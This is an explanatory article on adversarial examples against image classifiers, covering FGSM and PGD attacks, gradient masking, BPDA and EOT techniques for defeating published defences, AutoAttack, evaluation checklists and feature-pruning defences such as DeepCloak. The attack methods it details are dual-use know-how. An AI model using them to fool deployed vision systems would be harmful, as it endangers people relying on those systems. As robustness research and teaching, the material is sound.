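# Feature pruning and GAN-based defences for image classifiers

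## Adversarial examples, pruning and generative networks

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "panda" or "stop sign". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. One family of defences prunes the classifier by removing parts of the network's internal computation that an attacker could exploit. Another uses generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic images. A defender can use a GAN to clean a suspect picture before classification or to make extra training data. Both families are appealing largely because they may protect a classifier that is already trained.

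The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes adversarial examples as evasion attacks, which target a model already in use, whereas poisoning attacks tamper with the training. The well-known cases it lists include stop signs that a vision system misread as speed limit signs and altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes.

### The definition, and the budget

Let C be the classifier, x an image, y its true label and x′ the altered image. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes two goals. An untargeted attack succeeds when C(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only when C(x′) = t, where t is a wrong class the attacker chose beforehand.

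Neither condition is enough by itself, since an attacker could meet both by swapping the panda for a photograph of a gibbon. So the definition also limits the size of the change:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The perturbation budget ε is meaningful only for a specified norm ‖·‖. The l-infinity norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attacker can change every value by up to ε. The l2 norm measures straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An l2 budget limits the combined change, so an attacker can concentrate most of it on a few pixels. Budgets in the two norms are not comparable. For example, a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by 8/255 gives an l-infinity change of about 0.03 but an l2 change of about 1.74.

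In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued for measuring the largest change to any pixel value because image files have limited precision. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel value and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes. Their best-known demonstration used ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record once the network has converted it to real numbers, and made the network relabel a correctly classified panda as a "gibbon".

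Later work mostly allows larger perturbations. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) let each pixel change by up to 0.3 on MNIST (handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1) and by up to 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy with a limit of 0.7, which cannot be a valid measure of robustness because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can make the whole image grey. A norm also only approximates what people notice, and Mądry and colleagues left better measures of visual similarity to future research.

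### A linear example

In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) look for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. Nobody can compute this change exactly for a deep network of any real size, but a one-line formula gives it for a linear classifier.

Suppose the classifier computes a score w·x, the sum of each input times its weight, and picks the class by the score's sign. If the attacker may move each input by at most ε, the best plan is to move every input by the full ε in whichever direction pushes the score towards zero. That shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The smallest l-infinity change that reaches the decision boundary is therefore

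distance = |w·x| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With weights (1, 3) and input (1, 0.1), the score is 1 × 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3. The absolute weights add up to 4, so the distance is 1.3 / 4 = 0.325. Subtracting 0.325 from both inputs gives (0.675, −0.225), where the score is 0.675 − 0.675 = 0, and any further step in the same direction flips the class.

In the l2 norm, the denominator becomes the length of the weight vector, √10, and the distance is about 0.411. The best change is now (−0.13, −0.39), where the input with three times the weight changes three times as much.

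With two inputs, 0.325 is a large change. But Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that, for a fixed maximum change per input, the shift in the score grows with the number of inputs. If the score stays at 1.3 and the average weight at 2, but there are 3,072 inputs, the distance falls to about 0.0002. Changes too small to see then add up to a large change in the score. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions to the score mostly cancel.

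### FGSM and PGD

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that they are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is that trick:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and L is the loss, a number that is large when the output is far from the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓL gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. FGSM keeps only the gradient's sign and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear classifier, this is the optimal l-infinity attack. On a logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s, FGSM raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. On a deeper network that classified all ten digits, the same budget produced an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

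One step is crude when the loss surface bends. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their own method, which re-linearises the classifier after each small move, needed perturbations about five times smaller than FGSM's. Projected gradient descent (PGD) also takes many small steps, and checks the budget after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π puts the image back inside the budget if a step takes it outside. In the l-infinity norm, this means clipping each pixel value to within ε of its original. Attackers usually start from a random point inside the budget, and may restart several times and keep the best result.

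PGD could get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their loss values were nearly the same. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. The conjecture applies to networks whose gradients are informative, and some defences make the gradients uninformative without removing the adversarial examples.

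### What the attacker knows, and what an accuracy figure means

Both formulas need the gradient, and computing it requires the model's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and knows the defence. A black-box attacker either works from the model's outputs alone or trains a substitute model and attacks that, because the resulting examples often fool the original model too. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that it is unreasonable to assume a defence will stay secret even in the black-box case, and that robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not the reverse.

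Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack and budget. These are the figures that Mądry and colleagues report for a single CIFAR-10 network, which they had trained to resist attack, at an l-infinity budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Source of the gradients | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 87.3% |
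| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

The network is the same in every row. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary copy do almost no damage, but a white-box attack makes the network fail on more than half the images. Robust accuracy is an upper bound because a better attack might reduce it further. Later researchers therefore insisted on adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs around the particular defence, and on standard batteries such as AutoAttack.

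### From pixels to features, and what can be pruned

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, say 3 by 3. The network slides each filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. It then applies a function to the sum to produce a number called an activation. This function is usually the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A filter with positive weights on its left side and matching negative weights on its right gives large activations along vertical edges that are brighter on the left, and zeros over blank sky.

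A feature map is the grid of activations from one filter. A pooling step shrinks each map, typically by keeping the largest number in every 2 by 2 block. The next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of maps, which lets successive layers respond to corners, textures and eventually parts of objects. The network ends with fully connected layers, in which a separate weight connects each activation to each unit of the next layer, and the last layer outputs one score per class. In the broad sense, a feature is any quantity that the network computes and uses to classify, whether a single activation or a whole map.

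The small MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, each followed by pooling, and then a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. If the filters preserve the image size, pooling shrinks the 28 by 28 digit to 14 by 14 and then to 7 by 7, which leaves 64 × 49 = 3,136 activations after the second pooling step.

A defender can cut such a network at several places:

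- Pruning a weight sets one connection to zero for good.
- Pruning a filter removes its whole feature map. In the network above, dropping one filter of the second layer takes out 49 activations and about 50,000 weights that lead from them.
- Pruning an activation sets it to zero for the picture at hand. The weights stay, and the next picture may lose different activations.
- Pruning a feature means choosing quantities that an attacker can move easily and setting those to zero, permanently or for one input.

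The share of weights or activations that are zero is the sparsity.

Pruning could make a classifier more or less robust. In the linear formula, setting a weight to zero shrinks the denominator, which increases the distance to the boundary, but it also removes that input's contribution to the score, which may reduce the distance. The same trade-off applies to the final layer of a deep network, which is a linear classifier with features in place of pixels. However, the attacker's budget limits changes to the pixels, and a tiny change to the pixels can change a feature greatly.

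Engineers prune networks mostly to make them smaller and faster. *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) proposes pruning with only clean images as a defence, and reports substantial gains. Those gains came in tests where an attacker without white-box access ran FGSM, a one-step attack, on a different architecture from the victim's.

### Generators and discriminators

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN as a game between two networks. The generator G takes a latent vector z, a list of random numbers, and turns it into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data and not from G. Training pulls the two in opposite directions on one quantity:

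min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average runs over real images x and the second over latent vectors z. Each round updates the discriminator's weights to raise the quantity, then the generator's weights to lower it. Early on, when the fakes are obvious, the second term gives almost no gradient, so in practice one trains G to raise log D(G(z)) instead. With unlimited capacity, the game has a unique solution, in which the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones and D outputs one half everywhere.

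Real networks lack that guarantee. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the usual conditions for convergence fail once both players are neural networks. One common failure is collapse, in which the generator maps many different latent vectors to nearly the same image. This matters to a defender because a generator that never learned to draw a certain kind of 7 is no use for cleaning pictures of it. A plain GAN also has no built-in way to map an image back to its latent vector, so anyone who wants the vector has to search for it.

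### Adversarial training, the baseline

Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, warn that "adversarial training" has one meaning for GANs and another for defences. For defences, it means training the classifier on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote the objective as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

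where S is the set of changes that the budget allows. The inner maximum is the attack: find the change δ that hurts most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, on the pictures that the attack has just produced. If the resulting loss were close to zero, no permitted change could fool the network. In practice PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so what comes out is a measured robustness and not a proof.

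Robustness depends heavily on the choice of inner attack. In the earlier paper on adversarial examples, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images, and the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 91%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, networks trained on FGSM images learn to handle those images and have no robustness to PGD. Training against PGD produced the 45.8% in the table above. Later adversarially trained networks do considerably better, but the method is still the one a new defence has to beat.

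Adversarial training with PGD takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training, because seven PGD steps per image add seven gradient computations to every weight update. It also needs larger networks, since small ones trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class. Accuracy on clean images falls too, from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% after adversarial training for the wide CIFAR-10 architecture.

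A defence that sits in front of a classifier avoids the need to retrain it. This is useful to someone who already has a working classifier and may not have its training data, since organisations, as NIST observes, increasingly build on models that others have pre-trained. Defense-GAN works this way, replacing each incoming image with a close match from a generator. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that it fits any classifier because it leaves the classifier's structure and training alone, but that it seems to give up a lot of accuracy in exchange. *Defense-GAN* (2018) also reports that a poorly trained GAN hurts performance on both clean and adversarial images, and that the defence's settings may be hard to tune without knowing the attack.

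## How an attacker adapts to a defence

When PGD barely lowers a defended classifier's accuracy, the defence may have removed most of the adversarial examples within the perturbation budget, or they may all still be there and PGD failed to find them. An evaluator cannot tell which from the accuracy alone.

A simple change to a network can make PGD fail, such as multiplying its logits (the raw class scores it turns into probabilities) by 100. The highest score stays the highest, so every image keeps its label and every adversarial example still works. But PGD usually uses the gradient to increase the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, and this gradient shrinks with the probability of the wrong classes. With two classes and a lead of 5 for the correct one, the wrong class has a probability of about 0.007. Multiplying the logits by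 100 raises the lead to 500 and lowers that probability to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero too, so PGD has no direction to move in.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero in a CIFAR-10 defence published by Atzmon and colleagues, and that PGD was ineffective against it. Dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) also reports zero gradients, in classifiers trained on voting datasets. These classifiers often put all their confidence in one class, and the paper traces the problem to the limits of floating-point arithmetic.

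Researchers call this gradient masking. It matters because a defender has to show that no attack works, while a single working attack refutes the defence. A failed attack is evidence of robustness only to the extent that it would have succeeded on a classifier that was not robust.

### Three ways to hide a gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences whose design necessarily masks the gradient, rather than networks that learn to mask it during training. They call the result "obfuscated gradients" and describe three forms.

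Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. They usually result from an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding, but numerical instability can also cause them. One defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel either leaves the row unchanged or flips a digit, so the attacker has no useful gradient to follow.

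A defence has stochastic gradients when it makes random choices each time it runs, such as randomly resizing the image or, in stochastic activation pruning, dropping random activations. An attacker who computes the gradient once gets it for one set of random choices, and the classifier will make different choices next time.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence puts the image through a long loop of computation before classifying it. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, multiplies together factors from each pass through the loop. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to about 14,000, so the gradient becomes too small or too large for an attacker to use.

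Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that all claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially, while staying within the budget and assumptions set in each paper. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training.

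### Replacing a step that has no gradient

Attackers use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) against defences that shatter gradients. A network computes its output in a forward pass and its gradient in a backward pass. BPDA runs the real defence on the forward pass, so the attacker always sees what it does to the image. On the backward pass, BPDA replaces the operation that shatters the gradient with a smooth approximation.

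A linear classifier with weights (1, 3) gives the input (1, 0.1) a score of 1.3, and the label changes when the score drops below zero. Suppose a defence rounds each input value to one decimal place before classification. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so by the chain rule the gradient through the defence and classifier is also zero, and FGSM and PGD leave the input unchanged.

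But g(x) is always close to x, and the derivative of x with respect to itself is 1. So the attacker pretends on the backward pass that g is the identity:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the point g(x)

This gives the gradient (1, 3), so the attacker knows to lower both inputs. Suppose each step lowers both by 0.02. After two steps the input is (0.96, 0.06), which still rounds to (1.0, 0.1), so the score has not changed. An attacker who watched only the score might give up. After the third step the input is (0.94, 0.04), which rounds to (0.9, 0.0), and the score falls to 0.9. After 18 steps the input is (0.64, −0.26), which rounds to (0.6, −0.3), and the score is −0.3, so the label has flipped.

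The rounding increases the distance to the boundary from 0.325 to 0.35, a small gain in real robustness. It also completely defeats naive gradient attacks, so evaluating it with plain PGD would have made both effects look like robustness.

In a deep network, BPDA's gradient is only approximate, so it often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. The identity function works as a stand-in only where the defence returns something close to its input. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues instead used a ramp that rises gradually once the pixel passes each threshold. The defence's designers had measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with their own attack at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and BPDA reduced it to 0%. Using the stand-in on the forward pass as well as the backward pass was many times less effective, presumably because the attack then targets a different classifier.

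An attacker can also get around a defence that runs an optimisation loop by using what Athalye and colleagues call reparameterisation. If the loop maps every image to one in a permitted set, the attacker writes x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the loop would leave unchanged. Then g(h(z)) = h(z), so the attacker can leave the loop out of the calculation and search over z. This approach suits Defense-GAN, though the defence's imperfect search for z complicates the attack. BPDA can also bypass a loop. Against PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean images before classification, it cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 46% to 9%.

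### Averaging over random choices

A randomised defence picks a transformation t afresh for each image. The attacker knows the distribution of t but not the draw, and therefore wants an image that fools the classifier on average. Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

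At every step the attacker draws n transformations, computes a gradient for each and moves along the mean.

How much averaging helps the attacker depends on how noisy the gradient is. Suppose one coordinate of the gradient has a true mean of 0.1, and the defence's randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single sample has the right sign about 54% of the time. Averaging n samples divides the standard deviation by √n. With 400 samples it falls to 1/20 = 0.05, so the true mean is two standard deviations from zero and the average has the right sign about 98% of the time.

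Fewer samples are often enough, because the attack takes many steps and errors in different steps partly cancel. With 20 samples, the sign is right about 67% of the time. If the true gradient stays about the same over 100 steps, roughly 67 steps go in the right direction and 33 in the wrong one, a net gain of 34. With one sample per step, the net gain is 8, which is less than its random variation of about 10. Using 20 samples requires computing 20 gradients per step instead of one.

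Xie and colleagues proposed randomly resizing each image and padding it randomly with zeros. They tested an attack over a small, fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and called an attack over many more patterns "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation (EOT) samples new patterns at each step instead of using the whole set. Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce accuracy to 0.0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

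An attacker can combine the two techniques. One defence rebuilt each image from small patches of clean pictures, a process that is both random and non-differentiable. Athalye and colleagues averaged over the randomness, used BPDA to approximate the gradient of the patching step, and again reduced accuracy to 0%. The defence had kept accuracy above 60% in its designers' tests.

### AutoAttack, a standard battery

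Designing a custom attack takes skill and time, and the attacker has to choose step sizes and losses by hand. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to give a reasonable estimate of robustness without any tuning. It runs four attacks and counts a classifier as robust on an image only if all four fail.

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks progress at fixed points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. One version climbs the cross-entropy loss. The other tries nine wrong classes in turn, using a loss based on the difference of logits ratio:

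DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class. For logits of 10, 4 and 1, with the first correct, DLR is −6/9, or about −0.67. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.67, so the trick that opened this section does not work on it. (The targeted version adjusts the formula to aim at a chosen class, but is equally indifferent to scale.)

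The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses only the class scores, not gradients, and makes up to 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein applied the battery to 49 deterministic models from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all cases but one, where it came within 0.03 points. In 13 cases the drop exceeded 10 points, and in 8 it exceeded 30. Three CIFAR-10 networks, by Mądry and colleagues, Atzmon and colleagues, and Pang and colleagues, illustrate why it helps to have four different attacks. The budgets are all about 8/255, and the figures are percentages of test images classified correctly:

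| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

The three gradient attacks give results within half a point of each other on the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The network of Pang and colleagues appears almost perfectly robust when the attack uses one loss, but not robust at all when it uses the other.

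AutoAttack is less reliable against randomised defences. Croce and Hein had to modify it for them by averaging 20 gradients per step, making Square Attack average over 20 runs, and dropping FAB, which returns images so close to the decision boundary that a slightly different random draw undoes the misclassification. The modified version still reduced accuracy below the reported figures in all nine of their tests. But *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) judged AutoAttack ineffective against classifiers that transform their inputs at random. With 10-sample EOT, it left accuracy higher than a tailored attack did.

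*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports the opposite for networks that pick one member of an ensemble at random. AutoAttack was very effective against these networks, and when the members had only ordinary training, even plain PGD without averaging found images that fooled all of them. The two results are compatible, because randomness barely hinders an attacker if an image that fools one member tends to fool the others. *A Curious Case* also describes ensembles with more varied members, against which plain PGD failed.

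Defences that adapt to each input are even harder to evaluate. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) points out that they may use up to hundreds of times the computation of an ordinary classifier, and every attack step repeats that computation. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) exclude three kinds of classifier from *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, because they know of no standard test that is reliable for them: those with zero gradients, those with random components and those that run an optimisation loop on each image. These exclusions cover many pruning and GAN-based defences, including random pruning and searching a GAN for a matching image.

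### Building an attack for one defence

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen such defences from leading conferences, before knowing how their attacks would fare, and got past all of them. They offered the original authors code or adversarial examples to check, and the authors acknowledged that the attacks worked in every case but one, where nobody replied. Most of the defended classifiers were no more accurate under attack than an undefended baseline.

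The attacks needed no new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues think many of the original evaluations failed because the evaluators reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without considering what would beat the new one. Tramèr's group starts by reading the paper and source code for reasons the defence might fail. They then write a loss function that gradient-based methods should be able to optimise, choose an algorithm to optimise it, examine what goes wrong, and repeat. They first try something close to plain gradient descent on the whole defence, including preprocessing, and add complications only if that fails, because a simple attack's failure is easier to diagnose. If a defence has many parts, defeating one or two of them is often enough.

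Most of the work in adapting an attack goes into designing the loss function. Tramèr and colleagues want it to be consistent, meaning that a higher loss always gives a stronger attack. Cross-entropy can be inconsistent. For example, with ten classes, an attacker might push the correct class down to 40% while the other nine stay under 7% each. The loss is 0.92, but the classifier still picks the correct label. Another image, with the correct class at 45% and a single wrong class at 55%, fools the classifier with a loss of only 0.80. An attacker who maximised cross-entropy perfectly would therefore choose the first image, where the attack fails. The attacker can avoid this problem by targeting one wrong class at a time. Against defences that try to detect adversarial examples, a good alternative is to perturb the input until its internal features match those of a clean image from another class.

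When gradients remain poor even with a good loss, the attacker can maximise that loss with a method that only queries the model. For example, the standard battery of attacks reduced a k-winners-take-all network's accuracy to 18.5%, and Square Attack with 30 restarts then reduced it to 7.4%.

Tramèr and colleagues warn that if a defence combined with adversarial training weakens the attack used in training, the network learns to resist a weak attack. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training, for example, made the classifier less robust. The encoding's designers reported 80% accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.031, but Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, whereas adversarial training alone kept about 50%.

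Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. Croce and Hein's position is largely consistent with this, as they offer AutoAttack as a minimum test. Language models may make such automation possible. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether a language model agent could break published defences unaided. It broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. With a stronger model the figures were 54% and 21%. These results are for models from early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

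### Signs that the attack has failed

An evaluator who sees high robust accuracy needs some way to tell a strong defence from a broken attack. Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack could have taken that step too, so it is probably stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. The white-box attacker has all the same information and more. In the table above, Square Attack leaves 35.8% on the network of Pang and colleagues while the cross-entropy attack leaves 89.5%.
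- An unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero. With no limit, the attacker could replace the image with one of another class.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
- A larger budget does not produce more successes. Every perturbation allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed.

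Each of these is a contradiction, which shows that the attack is not working properly. RobustBench checks for one of them automatically, printing a warning when Square Attack lowers the accuracy left by the gradient attacks by more than 0.2 points.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* adds tests that can be run without first finding a contradiction. One is to double the number of attack steps and see whether the attack improves. Another is to fix a randomised defence to a single draw. If the attack still fails, the attack is faulty. A third is to remove the part of the system that supposedly provides the protection and check that the attack now works. The paper calls its checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and warns that some completely ineffective defences would probably pass all of it.

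*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) offers a more direct test of whether an attack is strong enough to evaluate a defence. The test turns the defended network into a two-class classifier in which every test image is guaranteed to have at least one adversarial example within the perturbation budget, then runs the original attack. A good attack should find an adversarial example nearly every time. One published attack succeeded on only 4% of images, so it was weak evidence for the robustness claim that relied on it. However, some weak attacks also pass the test.

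*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) corrects an earlier version of the report, in which a bug made the perturbations ten times larger than the budget allowed. The corrected attack still reduced the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11% at a budget of 8/255. The defence combined random noise with an ensemble of internal layers, and both masked the gradient, a problem Athalye and colleagues had described six years earlier.

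Recent guidance mostly tightens these older rules. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, blame unreliable results on mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets. Their AttackBench runs attack implementations under the same conditions and ranks them to help evaluators choose a good one. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, combines over 50 attacks with an automatic check for gradient masking and reports the worst result across several norms, though this is one independent researcher's framework. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still describes robustness figures as particularly sensitive to the attack's configuration and implementation. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which measures robustness for a different purpose, relies on the 2019 checklist and AutoAttack.

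### Is the white-box attacker too strong?

A defender may object that such a test is unfair, because real attackers rarely have the classifier's weights, let alone the source code of its defence, and cannot compute thousands of gradients through it. A defender who only wants to protect a particular system would see no reason to test it against an attacker it will never face.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends that security papers model a realistic adversary, and Athalye and colleagues ask only that a threat model give the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query the classifier. A defender may therefore keep the weights secret, as long as the threat model says so. An attacker limited to queries has a harder task, and how much harder depends on how the classifier is deployed.

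Evaluators still assume a white-box attacker, partly because of Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should remain secure when everything about it is public except a small secret, such as a key. The secret should be easy to replace if it leaks, and nobody should be able to work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image meet these requirements, but a fixed random vector added to the classifier's output does not, because an attacker can subtract the expected output to recover the vector. Weights are also a poor secret, because replacing them means training another network, and adversarial examples made on a substitute network may also work on the replacement.

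Some people also study adversarial examples to learn how badly a classifier can fail, even when no one is attacking it. Random testing is poor at finding rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. A white-box attack instead uses the classifier's internal details to search for inputs that make it fail.

The objection that white-box attackers are unrealistic does not justify masking gradients, because masking obstructs those same attackers. The adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding kept 80% accuracy against its designers' own white-box attack, but only 67% against adversarial images made on another network, which require no access to the defended network's gradients.

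## Masking the features an attacker changes most

One way to harden a trained classifier is to find the features that attacks exploit, which is the hard part, and set them to zero. A fixed mask only multiplies some features by zero and the rest by one, so it doesn't obstruct gradients as some other defences do. An evaluator can therefore run PGD on the masked network as easily as on the original.

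### The argument from unnecessary features

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, compare the classifier with an "oracle", the process that produces the true labels (for photographs, a human annotator). The classifier and the oracle each extract features from the picture and apply a simple decision rule to them. An adversarial example is an altered picture that stays very close to the original in the oracle's feature space and keeps the oracle's label, but changes the classifier's label.

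They call a classifier "strong-robust" if such pictures almost never exist. They prove that, except for some badly behaved classifiers, this holds exactly when any two pictures that are close in the oracle's features are also close in the classifier's. A single extra feature in the classifier breaks this condition. Suppose a person recognises a handwritten 0 by its shape, while the classifier also uses the brightness of one corner of the background. By changing that corner, an attacker can move the picture in the classifier's feature space without moving it in the person's.

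This gives four cases:

| Features the classifier uses | Strong-robust? | Can it be accurate? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly the oracle's | Yes | Yes |
| All of the oracle's, plus others | No | Yes |
| Only some of the oracle's | Yes | No |
| Some of the oracle's, plus others | No | No |

The third row includes a classifier that gives every picture the same label, which makes it impossible to fool but useless. Wang and colleagues think deep networks are among the classifiers with extra features. They also suggest that different networks learn similar unnecessary features, which would explain why adversarial examples made on one network often fool another.

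The theorem gives a reason to remove unnecessary features but no way of finding them, since nobody can list the features a person uses. It also sets no limit on how much an attacker can change an unnecessary feature, so a feature with a tiny weight is enough to make a classifier fail the definition. An attacker limited to 8/255 per pixel might gain nothing from changing the same feature.

### DeepCloak

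The same research group turned the argument into a defence. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *DeepCloak*, treat a feature as unnecessary if attacks change it a lot. Their algorithm needs a trained network and some of its training images:

1. Make an adversarial version x′ᵢ of each training image xᵢ.
2. Run both versions through the network as far as the last layer of features, which gives g(xᵢ) and g(x′ᵢ).
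3. For each feature, add up the absolute differences over all the images: v = Σ |g(xᵢ) − g(x′ᵢ)|.
4. Pick the m features with the largest totals.
5. Insert a mask just before the final linear layer that multiplies those m features by 0 and the others by 1.

The procedure takes little compute because it requires no retraining and only a subset of the training images. But v measures only how far a feature moves, not the feature's weight in the final layer or how much it helps on clean images.

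Gao and colleagues tested the masks with FGSM at a strength of 10, presumably on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. They used three networks trained on CIFAR-10 and a small one trained on MNIST. The ResNets are deep networks with shortcut connections between layers, and VGG is an older design without them. Accuracies are percentages, before and after masking:

| Network | Features | Share masked | Under FGSM | Clean |
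| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet, 164 layers | 256 | 1% | 29.6 → 39.2 | 94.3 → 93.7 |
| ResNet, 164 layers | 256 | 2% | 29.6 → 42.3 | 94.3 → 91.3 |
| Wide ResNet | 640 | 10% | 25.5 → 29.7 | 95.4 → 94.6 |
| VGG | 512 | 10% | 23.6 → 26.3 | 93.6 → 93.4 |
| Small MNIST network | 200 | 10% | 55.9 → 58.4 | 98.3 → 98.1 |

The result on the 164-layer ResNet is striking because 1% of 256 features is only two or three. It is also the exception, as the other networks gained between 2.5 and 4.2 points after losing 10% of their features. Even on the ResNet, masking more than 2% brought no further gain, and at 6% the network scored 41.7% under attack and 90.2% on clean images.

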